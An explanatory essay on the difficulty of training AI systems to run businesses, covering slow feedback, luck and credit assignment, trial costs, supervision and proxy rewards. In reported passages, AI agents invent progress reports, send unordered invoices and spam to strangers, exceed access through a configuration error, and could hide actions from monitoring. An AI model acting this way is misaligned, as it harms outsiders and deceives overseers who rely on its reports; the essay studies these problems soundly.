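For a fixed end date, effective training is greatest when the run lasts 1/ln 4.05 years, or 8.6 months. This is also Epoch's median estimate, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2 months. By this formula, a developer with a deadline three years away gets nearly six times as much effective training by waiting 27 months to start as by starting immediately. Run lengths have grown by about 40% a year since 2020, and Epoch expects them to reach the limit around 2027.

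Epoch's estimate is about runs that keep expensive chips busy throughout. A developer waiting for companies to mature could use the chips for something else, so the estimate doesn't make three-year trials uneconomic in themselves. But it does mean that a training run would normally end long before a company started at the same time had a three-year result. The developer would have to record the old AI's decisions and their outcomes, then use those records to train a model about four runs later.

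## Luck and credit: what a company's result says about its decisions

A developer who has waited three years for a company's result still has to separate skill from luck and good decisions from bad ones.

### How many companies a comparison takes

Suppose 10% of the companies run by one policy succeed, and a new policy raises that to 12%. An investor would be delighted with a fifth more successes. To detect such a difference, researchers usually want no more than a 5% chance of seeing a difference where there is none (the significance level) and at least an 80% chance of noticing a real one (the power). Each policy then has to run

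$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

companies, where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. The z-values come from the normal curve and are 1.96 for 5% significance and 0.84 for 80% power. With rates of 10% and 12%, this gives 7.85 × 0.1956 / 0.0004, or about 3,840 companies for each policy.

An investor with 500 companies, half under each policy, would detect the improvement only about 11% of the time. In roughly one such experiment in five, the worse policy would have more successes. Bigger improvements are easier to detect. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% takes only about 200 companies per policy, but detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 because so few companies succeed.

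Average profit is noisier still when a few companies account for much of the total. Suppose 90% of companies end up worth nothing, 9.9% are worth $10 million and 0.1% are worth $1 billion. The billion-dollar companies then account for about half of the average value. If a new policy makes both kinds of success a fifth more common, the developer needs about 110,000 companies per policy to detect the gain in average value. A group of 3,840 would contain about four billion-dollar companies under the old policy and four or five under the new one, so a single lucky company could hide the improvement or make it look twice as large. The developer could reduce the noise by capping the score that any one company can earn. But training on a capped score favours safe, modest businesses, which is a problem if the investor wants billion-dollar ones.

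Training doesn't have to meet this standard at every step. A noisy update still moves the policy in the right direction on average, and many of the errors presumably cancelled out over the 10,400 steps of DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training. When each result takes three years, there is time for only a few rounds, so the errors have much less chance to cancel and each round needs better evidence.

### How much depends on the chief executive

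Studies of human managers give a rough idea of how much a company's result reflects the person in charge. Researchers take many firms' annual return on assets (profit as a percentage of assets) over many years and estimate how much of the variation is associated with the calendar year, the industry, the firm and finally the chief executive. The last share is called the "CEO effect". Quigley and Graffin (2017), in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance*, cite one set of results as typical: 3.6% for the year, 11.8% for the industry, 19.1% for the firm and 13.4% for the chief executive. About half of the variation remained unexplained.

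In 2014 Markus Fitza, a management researcher, argued that chance could produce most of the CEO effect. He found an effect of 17.7% in data on 1,425 large American firms from 1993 to 2012, then replaced every profit figure with a random number and repeated the analysis. The random data had an average CEO effect of 13.3%, although no chief executive could have influenced those numbers. That left only 3.9 to 5.0% that he could clearly distinguish from chance.

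Random data produces a CEO effect because a typical tenure is too short for good and bad luck to balance out, as Fitza explains in Fierce Healthcare's *The 'CEO effect' overblown, researcher says*. The average of five random numbers is rarely zero, and the method attributes the difference to whoever was in charge. In pure noise, each additional chief executive in the analysis explains, on average, a share of the variation equal to one divided by the number of annual results. Quigley and Graffin's sample had 3,627 chief executives, 1,399 firms and 20,348 annual results, so chance alone should give (3,627 − 1,399)/20,348, or about 11%, and they got 11.0% when they repeated Fitza's test.

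But Quigley and Graffin argued that he had subtracted too much. Real profits are only partly noise, so the artefact is smaller in real data than in random data. Adjusted R-squared, a standard statistical correction that allows for this, reduced the CEO effect from 18.0% to 13.0% in their real data and from 11.0% to zero in the random data. They also used a multilevel model, which treats chief executives as grouped within firms and firms within industries. It gave a CEO effect of 21.8% for the real data and 0.1% for the random data.

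These corrections deal with luck that changes from year to year, but some luck lasts for a whole tenure. Quigley and Graffin concede this, and give the example of Mary Barra, who inherited an ignition recall when she took over General Motors. They suggest that such events cancel out over many chief executives. That seems doubtful, because luck unrelated to skill makes some managers look better and others worse, which widens the overall spread between tenures that the method measures.

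Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that under more realistic assumptions about chance, the CEO effect is "almost indistinguishable" from chance whatever the method. Hambrick and Quigley (2014), in *Toward More Accurate Contextualization of the CEO Effect on Firm Performance*, took closer account of each chief executive's circumstances and found a much larger effect than usual. Keller, Glaum and colleagues (2023), in *The “CEO in context” technique revisited*, generally confirmed that finding with the same technique and a much larger sample. Rönkkö, Maheshwaree and Schmidt (2023), in *The CEO effect and performance variation over time*, used a model that allows for the tendency of good and bad years to persist. They concluded that the much larger estimates are spurious and that Fitza's claim is also unwarranted. The effect is probably real and moderate, but researchers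 still disagree on its size, even with two decades of accounts from over a thousand firms.

Even if chief executives have a moderate effect on results, it is unclear how much of any one result is due to them. By Quigley and Graffin's multilevel estimates, after allowing for year, industry and firm, differences between chief executives make up about 30% of the variation in one year's return and about 56% in a three-year average. The share that reflects skill must be lower, because these figures include any luck that lasts a chief executive's whole tenure.

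A startup is harder to judge than these firms. The studies leave out firms that had only one chief executive, because nobody can separate that person's effect from the firm's. An AI developer has an advantage because she can put the same policy in charge of hundreds of companies chosen at random. The studies also compare only people who were good enough to get the job, so a small CEO effect among them doesn't mean that an incompetent AI would do nearly as well.

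Founders who start several companies offer another test, because skill should carry over to the next company more than luck does. The best-known study covered several thousand venture-backed companies from 1986 to 2003 and counted a company as a success if it went public or filed to do so, according to strategy+business. Lerner (2010), one of the researchers, reports in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship and Venture Capital* that founders who had succeeded before had a 30% chance of success, compared with 18% for first-time founders and 20% for those who had failed.

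If stable skill alone explained founders' results, those who had failed would do worse than first-timers. Suppose 18% of founders succeed on each attempt, and 30% of those who succeed the first time succeed again. Then 5.4% would succeed both times and 12.6% only the second time, which is about 15% of the 82% who failed at first. The actual rate for founders who had failed was 20%, which suggests that founders learn from failure, or that investors back only the more promising ones again. The result could also be noise, since reliably telling 20% from 18% takes about 6,000 founders in each group.

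The 30% doesn't entirely reflect skill at running companies either. Gompers, Kovner and colleagues (2009), in *Performance Persistence in Entrepreneurship*, found that successful founders were persistently good at choosing the right industry and time. They also suggest that past success makes later success more likely, because suppliers and customers are readier to commit to a founder with a good record. An AI would learn about timing slowly, since each company provides only one example of when to start.

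### One score for thousands of decisions

Suppose the developer has enough companies to know that a policy works. She still has to find out which of its decisions to reinforce. The usual training method, called policy gradient, changes the model's adjustable numbers θ in the direction

$$g=(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{T}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$$

Here a_t is the decision at step t, s_t is the situation at the time, r is the final score and b is a baseline, such as the average score. Each term in the sum is the change to θ that would make one decision more likely. The same factor, r − b, multiplies every term, so if the company scores above the baseline, training reinforces the clever pricing and the disastrous hire equally.

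Such mistakes in assigning credit average out over enough trials, as they do for pointless detours in a correct answer, but this takes more trials when there are more decisions. Suppose 1,000 decisions each independently raise or lower the final profit by a similar amount. The other 999 then add noise to the algorithm's estimate of any one decision's effect, so the number of companies needed to measure that effect grows roughly in proportion to the number of decisions.

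The variance grows much faster with task length if a single mistake makes the whole task fail. Suppose each later step has a 90% chance of going right. A correct first step then leads to success 13.5% of the time in a 20-step task, but only 0.6% of the time in a 50-step task. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) describes this effect in language-model agents and notes that the variance can grow exponentially with length. Companies can usually survive a single mistake. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, includes the caveat that no single formula relates variance to length in every task.

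The problem appears even in short tasks. *Milestone-Guided Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Language Agents* (2026) trained a small model on simulated household chores by comparing whole attempts. The model succeeded on 76.7% of chores that needed at most four steps and 53.5% of those that needed more than seven. The same action in the same situation often got positive credit in one attempt and negative credit in another, depending on what happened later. After these opposing credits cancelled out, less than 20% of the learning signal remained.

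A baseline reduces the noise without changing the average direction of the update. A fixed baseline works poorly in long tasks, though, because the chance of success changes along the way. A value estimate V(s), like the one AlphaZero learned, predicts the final score from the current situation. The algorithm can then give each decision the credit

$$V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)$$

If signing a large customer raises a company's estimated chance of success from 10% to 25%, the decision that won the customer earns 15 points of credit immediately. A recession two years later doesn't take them away. The credits in a trial add up to its final score minus the initial estimate, so the method divides the result among the steps. But the estimates have to be accurate, and the developer can check them only against companies that have finished, or against early scores that may be misleading.

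Assigning credit more finely can even do harm when there are few trials. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) found that an action that happened to precede a few lucky successes may get far too much credit. Its remedy is to give less weight to an action's apparent advantage when there is little evidence for it. This raised success rates by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points on two benchmarks compared with an earlier step-by-step method. But it relies on attempts that pass through the same situation repeatedly, and two companies are hardly ever in the same situation.

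Another remedy is to reduce the number of steps the algorithm has to handle. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) compared tasks that had the same rules, required the same kind of reasoning and differed only in the number of steps. Increasing the number of steps alone made training severely unstable. According to the paper's lay summary, bundling several steps into one action and dividing the task into subgoals both made training more stable and improved results on Sudoku, the sliding-block puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation. Models trained on shorter versions of a task could often handle longer ones without further training.

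A developer could likewise let an AI choose "run a hiring round" as one action and leave a more specialised system to write the emails. Fewer decisions would then share the credit, but the company's result would still arrive three years later and depend on luck. Subgoals are also safer in a puzzle, where the rules determine whether a step was correct, than in a company, which can reach a target of 1,000 customers by selling at a loss.

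Allowing agents more steps per task during training has had mixed results. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) found that web agents trained this way learned significantly more slowly but did better in complex settings that required exploration. In *Elastic Horizon* (2026), allowing more steps helped on a benchmark of tasks that span several apps but destabilised training on another.

Theory gives a mixed answer on how much it costs to see only the final result. Chen, Jia and colleagues, in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, devised an algorithm for which the number of trials is at most of the order of

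$$\frac{C\,H^3}{\varepsilon^2}$$

where H is the number of steps, ε is the acceptable shortfall from the best policy and C measures how hard the possible situations are to explore. Doubling the length multiplies this bound by eight, which is expensive but far from hopeless. The result assumes that the learner's models can represent the true values and rewards. Chen and colleagues also constructed a problem with only two steps in which learning from final results takes exponentially more trials, as the number of relevant features grows, than learning from a reward at each step. So even a short task can be very hard if its result combines the effects of many features in an awkward way. Nobody knows which of these cases a company resembles.

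### When almost every attempt fails

All of these methods need some successes to learn from. If each trial succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p trials on average. An AI with a one-in-a-thousand chance of building a successful company would need an average of 1,000 companies to get its first success. A batch of 500 would have about a 61% chance of containing no successes, leaving nothing to reinforce. Even when a company succeeds, it may be the luckiest rather than the best run.

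Success is rare on long tasks even when the individual steps are manageable. *State Representation Shapes Long-Horizon Agent Learning and Transfer* (2026) tested a small model on tasks of 4, 8 and 16 steps. When all the earlier steps were correct, the model chose the right next step 42.5%, 36.9% and 35.9% of the time, respectively. When it had to take every step itself, it completed 10% of the four-step tasks and none of the longer ones. If errors were independent, a 35.9% success rate per step would give it about a one in 13 million chance of completing a 16-step task.

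One solution is to start with short tasks and lengthen them gradually. Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues (2025), in *h1*, linked grade-school math problems into chains in which each answer feeds into the next problem, and scored only the final answer. A model trained only on five-problem chains did not improve on long chains, because it solved too few of them. Training on single problems, then chains of two, and so on up to five raised accuracy on five-problem chains from 3.57% to 9.82%. They also proved that, under their assumptions, lengthening the chains gradually requires exponentially fewer samples than training at full length from the start.

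The same experiment suggests that skill at single steps isn't enough to solve chains of them. The untrained model solved 82.8% of single problems, so it would have solved 68.5% of two-problem chains if its errors were independent, but it solved only 35.1%. Motwani and colleagues think that longer chains require separate skills, such as keeping track of intermediate results. A curriculum for running a startup could begin with running a market stall for a week, but a good week at the stall is much weaker evidence of skill than a correct answer in arithmetic. It is also unclear whether managing a stall teaches the skills needed to manage two hundred people.

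Unlike these pass-or-fail tasks, a company can partly succeed. A company that lasts two years and repays half its investors' money has done better than one that fails in a month. Scoring that difference gives a weak learner something to improve on, although luck affects partial success too. A large language model would also start out knowing a lot about business, so its initial success rate might be well above one in a thousand.

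### Reasoning from the record

The problems of luck and credit look worst when the learner sees only a final score. A capable model could read the company's emails, accounts and meeting notes to work out why it succeeded or failed. In a statistical analysis, for example, the cost of General Motors' ignition recall counts against Barra, but anyone who reads the history can see that the recall resulted from decisions made years earlier. Similarly, if a company fails because its only supplier burned down, a sensible reader won't conclude that its pricing was bad.

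Correcting for outside events could greatly reduce the number of companies needed. If the outside events recorded in the history explain a share q of the variation in results, a comparison needs only about 1 − q times as many companies. If q is 90%, the number needed per policy falls from 3,840 to about 384. But the learner must correct only for events that the AI didn't cause, such as a recession. Correcting for low staff morale may remove the effect of the AI's own bad management.

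The record also leaves out what would have happened otherwise. It can show that customers complained about a price rise and then left, but not whether a lower price would have bankrupted the firm sooner. Several plausible explanations usually fit a company's history, and a model that relies on the wrong one will reinforce the wrong decisions. The reply is therefore strongest for events with a short, visible chain of causes, such as a lost contract or a missed delivery. It is weaker for slow influences such as strategy and culture, where many causes act at once. In those cases, the developer still needs results from many companies to check whether the model's explanations are right.

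## The cost of real trials and of supervising them

A developer who needs results from many companies has to pay for those companies. The cost of one trial is

$$C=K-V+G+S$$

where K is the capital the company spends, V is the value the developer gets back through profits or a sale, G is the cost of the computing that the AI uses, and S is the cost of supervising it. When a model practises mathematics, nearly all of the cost is G.

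Telling a policy with a 12% success rate from one with a 10% rate takes about 7,680 companies, half of them under each policy. If each company spends $1 million, a modest budget for three years of a software startup, this single comparison requires about $7.7 billion in capital before any of it is recovered.

### Money or time

AI developers already spend heavily on training models in software environments, which is cheaper than running real trials. For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or use these environments. An environment is software in which a model practises, such as a copy of a spreadsheet program, and each task in it has a grader, usually an automatic one. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product like Slack can cost $300,000. The company Mechanize estimates that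 training on one task uses roughly another $2,400 of computing.

At $4,400 for an expensive task and its computing, $7.7 billion would cover about 1.7 million tasks. The model can also attempt each task dozens of times from the same starting point, which is impossible with a real company. Several interviewees wanted tasks on which a model succeeds at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on training environments in the following year. Spending has probably grown since then. Fortune (2026) reported that developers now need full replicas of business software for their agents to practise in. Mercor, which sells such environments along with other training data, reached $2 billion in annual recurring revenue in June. The comparison of 7,680 companies would still cost nearly eight times the amount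 Anthropic discussed.

The comparison looks more affordable next to the cost of computing in data centres. Barber and Denain give a projection of about $19 billion for OpenAI's research and development computing in 2026. The comparison would cost about 40% of that, or about 13% a year if the companies spent their capital evenly over three years. Three such comparisons, one after another, would take nine years and cost about $23 billion, not much more than one year of OpenAI's projected research computing. Because each takes three years, no amount of money would fit a fourth into those nine years. The richest developers would therefore be limited by time more than by money, while a small firm could not afford nearly enough companies.

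Shorter trials would make money more of a constraint. If a month were enough to judge a company, the developer could run 12 comparisons a year instead of one every three years. But registering a company, building a product and finding the first customers might cost $100,000 however long the trial lasts. At 7,680 companies a month, setup alone would cost $9.2 billion a year.

### Live trials so far

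The published trials of AI-run businesses are tiny by comparison. Most put existing language models in charge of one small business, without training the models on the results.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a shop in the company's San Francisco office that a Claude model ran for about a month in spring 2025. The shop consisted of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers by text message. Employees of Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, restocked the shelves for an hourly fee and also played the wholesaler.

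The shop lost money, and its value fell most sharply when Claudius bought many metal cubes and priced them below cost. It also passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. Slow feedback was not the problem in these cases. One employee questioned a 25% employee discount when nearly all the customers were employees. Claudius agreed and announced an end to discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The feedback was immediate and correct, but the model didn't retain it. Anthropic suggested that reinforcement learning on business decisions might help in the longer term.

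Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) reports a better result from the experiment's second phase. Anthropic used newer models and gave them customer records, a web browser and a constant view of what each item had cost. Claudius also had to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. The business expanded to New York and London, and weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared.

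It is hard to tell which changes helped, because Anthropic kept altering the models, tools and instructions and had no second business run the old way for comparison. This is the credit assignment problem, and it arises here even in a business small enough to fit in an office kitchen. Anthropic thinks that the required checks were among the most useful changes. It is less sure about a second agent, which it installed as chief executive to keep Claudius disciplined. Discounts fell by about 80% after that, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, so the business may have become profitable despite the second agent. Andon Labs has also put an AI in charge of a café in Stockholm, according to HotNews.ro's *Un startup oferă un milion de dolari pentru o afacere*.

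*A journalist created a startup run almost entirely by AI agents* (Rock-Torcivia, 2026) describes how Evan Ratliff founded HurumoAI with an AI co-chief executive and other agents as heads of technology, sales and personnel. Within three months the company had a working prototype of an app that browses the web for people who want to procrastinate. By May 2026 the app had some users, but the company hadn't made any money.

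Ratliff estimated that 10% of what the agents told him was invented. One of them reported a 40% improvement in mobile performance when nobody had done any development work. Once an agent had made something up, it kept it in memory and later repeated it as fact. This is a serious problem for any method that learns from a company's records, because the agents write many of them. Somebody would have to check the reports against bank statements and working code. Ratliff, the only human executive, found that this checking gave him more work.

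Bottleneck Labs, a company that experiments with AI agents, has run two much shorter trials, both small, with a single run of each model. In *We Gave GPT 5.6 Sol a Real Business*, an OpenAI model had 24 hours, $350 and an existing iPhone app with 61 users. It finished with 66 users and no new revenue. The headline loss was $447, but the published balances fell by only $99.50, from $350.00 to $250.50, which is exactly the price of a campaign the agent had set up to pay 50 testers to use the app. The other $347.50 is presumably the cost of running the model.

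Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) makes that explanation more likely, because it does count computing as a loss. Seven models each had $300, a computer and 72 hours to make as much money as possible. They earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Their combined balance fell by $359.80, from $2,100.00 to $1,740.20, and running the models cost about $2,800. The total is about $3,160, which matches the reported loss of nearly $3,200. The $12,431 in the headline is the value of invoices that two of the agents sent to strangers for work nobody had ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all of them, so the figure is neither income nor a loss.

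The zero revenue is weak evidence of whether these models could run a business, since many sound businesses earn nothing in their first three days. The tests are more useful for estimating computing costs. Running one model for three years would cost about $146,000 at the rate of $400 per 72 hours, or about $380,000 at $347.50 a day. The lower figure may be too low for a busy company, because most of the seven agents were asleep most of the time.

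Skyfall AI, a San Francisco startup, has started longer trials. In July 2026 it planned to buy a small software or online retail business for up to $1 million, give its AI control of pricing, marketing, customer support, finance and operations, and double the revenue within six months, according to PYMNTS's *An AI Is About to Become a First-Time CEO* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that by 9 November Skyfall had bought three small digital businesses and put its system, Steve, in charge of them. One had increased its monthly revenue by 127.7%, another's revenue was still 3% below its level at purchase, and the third was too new to assess.

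Skyfall AI reported these figures itself. In its press release, the company describes the weaker business more favourably, saying its revenue has stabilised after five years of decline. Both descriptions can be true, but a declining business may also level off under any attentive new owner. Steve had been running the two older businesses for just over two months. The 127.7% rise is a promising start, but in a small business it may come from a few dozen new subscribers.

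Unlike the other systems, Steve changes its own code and instructions when results fall short of its forecasts. In one of Skyfall's two examples, Steve compared several versions of its customer emails and adopted the ones that did best. In the other, it added a rule for settling disputes after two of its agents kept passing the same website update back and forth. Lessons like these probably take hours or weeks to learn. Skyfall hasn't had time to find out whether Steve can learn from the results of a three-year strategy.

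### Why somebody has to watch

A bad business decision may break the law or harm people who never agreed to take part in an experiment, and someone must be legally responsible for the company. Even in Skyfall's original plan, people would sign the purchase documents, set up the bank accounts and file the taxes. Skyfall's co-founder Kaheer Suleman thinks people must remain responsible to some extent, according to Playtech.ro's *Un startup cumpără o companie ca să-i pună AI-ul director general*. In Anthropic's second phase, an employee proposed a contract fixing the price of onions for the following January. Claudius and its AI chief executive were ready to sign until another employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius also tried to hire a security guard for $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Neither mistake would have appeared in the shop's accounts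 at first, so a reward based on weekly profit wouldn't have discouraged either one.

Real trials can harm outsiders, and the cost formula leaves out that harm unless they sue. In Bottleneck Labs' seven-model test, one agent emailed strangers to advertise a code-checking service. When its email providers began to block the messages, it sent 50 invoices through the payment company Stripe, partly because Stripe would email the recipients itself. Another agent collected job seekers' addresses from a public forum and sent them repeated advertisements. Bottleneck Labs stopped both runs once it learned of the complaints. It could cancel the invoices but not take back the 2,797 emails that the seven agents had sent. Training might eventually teach an agent not to do this, but only after many more strangers had received such emails.

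A developer could have people review the riskiest decisions before the AI carries them out. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 decisions a day and a person reviews 5% of them for ten minutes each. That takes 500 minutes per company per day, so one reviewer working eight hours a day would fall behind by two decisions daily. The 7,680 companies in the comparison would need 64,000 hours of review daily, or 8,000 people on duty every day of the week. At $60 an hour, supervision would cost about $550,000 per company over three years, more than half as much as the capital.

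Even this much review would miss some harmful decisions. If one decision in 1,000 is seriously harmful and the process that selects decisions for review catches 95% of those, about 18 a year would still get through in each company.

How much human approval slows feedback depends on the length of the trial. A few extra days hardly change when a three-year result arrives, but approvals can hold up almost everything inside the company. If ten decisions each depend on the approval of the one before, and each waits overnight for a reviewer, they take ten days, although the AI could have made them all in a few minutes. A faster AI wouldn't shorten the wait, and it would give reviewers more to do. At an average of half a minute of review per decision, 10,000 decisions a day would require 5,000 minutes of review.

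Review also changes what the trial measures. If a reviewer blocks a ruinous contract, the company survives and training may reward the AI that proposed it. The developer can avoid this by immediately giving the blocked proposal a low score. That provides feedback in ten minutes instead of three years, but the score reflects the reviewer's opinion of the contract. A cautious reviewer would teach the AI not to propose unusual plans that would have worked.

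Fixed rules can reduce the amount of review. Skyfall's system sorts each action into one of four levels: carry it out, carry it out and notify the owner, ask for approval, or block it. An owner might allow refunds of up to $30 without approval. But that rule alone wouldn't stop an agent from issuing 200 refunds of $29 each, so the owner also needs to limit the total, and she has to anticipate such cases.

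Another model could do the reviewing, but Anthropic got discouraging results when it had an AI chief executive review Claudius's requests. The chief executive rejected more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Anthropic points out that the two agents used the same underlying model and shared many of its blind spots. A different model, or one trained specifically to review decisions, might do better.

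### When unsafe conduct stops training

Unsafe conduct can also interrupt training. In September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after one of its research models gained limited internet access through a configuration error. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, after tightening security and blocking internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic announced in August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks.

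Both pauses were short compared with the three years a company needs to produce a result. But a company still has customers to serve and wages to pay while training is paused. The developer would have to keep human managers ready to take over, which adds to S. If the managers ran the company for a month, the final result would partly reflect their decisions.

OpenAI's remedy would also be hard to apply here. An AI can learn to write code on an isolated computer, but running a real company requires contact with customers and suppliers. The developer could route every message through a filter, but that would require more supervision and add delay.

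The monitoring software can have faults too. According to the Straits Times article, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety evaluator, found a weakness in OpenAI's internal systems that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI has told them that it fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified this by late October. OpenAI has also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Given this record, outside businesses may want strong guarantees before they deal with thousands of experimental companies.

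### Companies that pay for their own feedback

A common reply to the cost argument is that a profitable company pays for its own trial. Whether it does depends on how often the companies succeed and how much each success is worth. Suppose every success returns $10 million and every failure returns nothing. The comparison of a 10% policy with a 12% policy then has roughly these costs over three years, taking $250,000 as the cost of computing:

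| | Per company | 7,680 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Capital | $1.00 million | $7.7 billion |
| Computing | $0.25 million | $1.9 billion |
| Supervision | $0.55 million | $4.2 billion |
| Total before recovery | $1.80 million | $13.8 billion |
| Recovered, at an average success rate of 11% | $1.10 million | $8.4 billion |
| Net cost | $0.70 million | $5.4 billion |

Counting only capital, the trials would break even if the AI succeeded 10% of the time. Computing and supervision costs raise that to 18%. Cheaper supervision could therefore improve the economics of these trials as much as a considerably better policy would.

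If more than 18% of the companies succeed, the trials make a profit overall. Suppose the developer compares a policy that succeeds 20% of the time with one that succeeds 22% of the time. Detecting the difference takes about 13,000 companies, which together make a profit of around $3.9 billion. The cost of learning is then only the $1.3 billion or so that the developer gives up by running half of the companies under the worse policy. But she still has to find about $23 billion before the profits arrive, and a market with room for 13,000 new companies.

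A single billion-dollar company would cover the full cost of more than 500 failures, but even a group of 500 companies may well not include one that successful.

Profit can also limit what the AI learns. The owner of a profitable AI-run shop has good reason to leave it alone, and the AI learns little about strategies it never tries. She may let the AI test a new email subject line, but she is unlikely to risk the whole shop to find out whether a different business would have earned more.

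None of the live trials has clearly paid for itself yet. The AI chief executive in Project Vend set a revenue target of $15,000 for one quarter. If the shop had reached that with a 50% margin, it would have earned about $80 a day, enough for 80 minutes of supervision at $60 an hour. Skyfall's growing business is more likely to pay for itself, but a few months of higher revenue don't show that it covers the purchase price and the engineers' time.

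Buying established businesses makes it easier to recover costs. Skyfall has set aside $2 million to buy five more startups, an average of $400,000 each. At that price, 7,680 companies would cost about $3.1 billion, and the developer could resell the ones that kept their value. Rocketable, which wants to run software businesses with AI agents in place of employees, advertises on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator for products that earn $250,000 to $600,000 a year. Suppose it paid $1.6 million for one that earns $400,000 a year. Computing and supervision at the rates in the table would take about $267,000 of that, leaving an annual return of about 8% on the purchase price, though savings on staff could raise it.

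An AI running a business that already works only has to avoid spoiling it, so the trial is more likely to pay for itself. For the same reason, a profit is weak evidence that the AI could have started the business itself.

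## Scoring decisions before the outcome is known

An owner who doesn't want to wait three years for a company's result can reward the AI for something she can observe sooner. Researchers call this a proxy reward. A proxy available after a month allows 36 rounds of feedback in three years instead of one, and a score that a computer gives to a written plan allows thousands. But the extra rounds help only if the decisions that score well also turn out well.

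### Early scores for a price rise

The bookkeeping firm that raises its annual subscription from $200 to $260 could start by asking experienced managers. People often find it easier to say which of two plans is better than to give either one a mark, so developers show them pairs. One plan might raise the price for everybody, and another only for new customers. A neural network called a reward model then learns a score r for each plan, such that the chance of an expert preferring plan A to plan B is

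$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

If plan A scores 1.1 higher than plan B, the reward model predicts that managers will choose A about 75% of the time. After training on enough comparisons, it can score new plans in seconds without the managers. But its scores only predict what managers prefer, so if most of them underestimate how many customers a price rise drives away, its scores for price rises will be too high.

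A rubric makes the standard explicit. Somebody writes a list of criteria, and a language model acting as judge decides whether the plan meets each one. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met, which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, write as

$$R=\frac{\sum_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

where w_k is the weight of criterion k and s_k is 1 if the plan meets it and 0 otherwise. For the price rise, the rubric might give 4 points for estimating how many customers will leave, 3 for comparing competitors' prices, 2 for trying the price on a few customers first and 1 for giving notice. A plan that skips only the trial would score 0.8. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that an ordinary verifiable reward is the special case with a single criterion, such as a match with the known answer. The weakness of the pricing rubric is that it rewards a plan for containing an estimate,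 even a bad one.

The developer can also score the intermediate steps. For example, a program can check whether the AI correctly calculated that the firm earns more at the new price as long as fewer than 23.1% of its customers leave. Scoring steps helps with credit assignment, but it doesn't reveal whether 10% or 40% of customers will leave. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *SARL* that step-by-step labels are also expensive to collect and don't extend well to tasks without clear checks.

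Finally, the firm can introduce the new price and watch what customers do. If renewal dates are spread evenly over the year, a firm with 6,000 customers will see about 500 of them decide whether to renew in the first month. Logins and complaints give weaker evidence about the rest. These measures can contradict both the managers and the model judge, so they are more valuable than another opinion. However, they take longer to collect, and the firm has to carry out the decision first.

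### Predicting the long-term result

Economists have a method for turning several early measures into one estimate of a late outcome. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, use two sets of data. The first comes from past records that contain both the early measures S and the final outcome Y, along with background characteristics X. The researcher uses them to estimate

$$\mu(s,x)=\mathbb{E}[\,Y\mid S=s,\;X=x\,]$$

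which is the average final outcome for cases with those early measures. This is the surrogate index. The second set comes from a new experiment in which only the early measures are available so far. The researcher calculates the index for everyone in the experiment, and the difference in its average between the two groups is the estimated long-term effect.

Suppose that in the bookkeeping firm's records, each extra dollar from a customer in the first quarter was associated with $5 more over three years, and each extra weekly login with $90 more. In a trial of the new price, first-quarter revenue rises by $12 per customer and weekly logins fall by 0.5. The index predicts a gain of 12 × 5 − 0.5 × 90, or $15 per customer, compared with $60 if it used revenue alone.

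The estimate is correct under three assumptions. The experiment must assign the new price at random, or in a way the researcher can adjust for. The relation between the early measures and the final outcome must be the same in the records as in the experiment. The decision must affect the final outcome only through the early measures, so that once we know them, also knowing which price a customer paid does not help us predict the final outcome. Athey and colleagues call this last assumption surrogacy.

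They tested the method on a job-training programme in California, using nine years of data from four sites. They set aside the long-term results from one site, Riverside, and estimated them from the other three. An index based on the first six quarters came close to the actual nine-year effect. For employment, its standard error was also 35% smaller, equivalent to having about 2.4 times as many participants. An early measure can therefore reduce the effect of luck as well as the delay, because it leaves out many later chance events.

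A test at *The Boston Globe* is closer to the price rise. In *Targeting for long-term outcomes*, Yang, Eckles and colleagues (2020) cut the price for 806 digital subscribers from $6.93 to $4.99 a week for eight weeks. They predicted long-term revenue from six months of revenue and reading habits, then used the predictions to derive a rule for choosing which subscribers should get a discount. After 18 months, they compared this rule with one based on actual revenue. The prediction-based rule earned an estimated $8 less per subscriber, with an uncertainty range from $24 less to $5 more. Rules that maximised revenue over the first one to six months did not detectably beat giving nobody a discount.

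The index also failed with only one month of data, because the discount hadn't ended yet and nobody had reacted to the price going back up. The bookkeeping firm's first-month revenue has the same problem. The *Globe*'s reported gain of $4–5 million over three years is weaker evidence than the 18-month comparison, because the gain was projected using the index itself.

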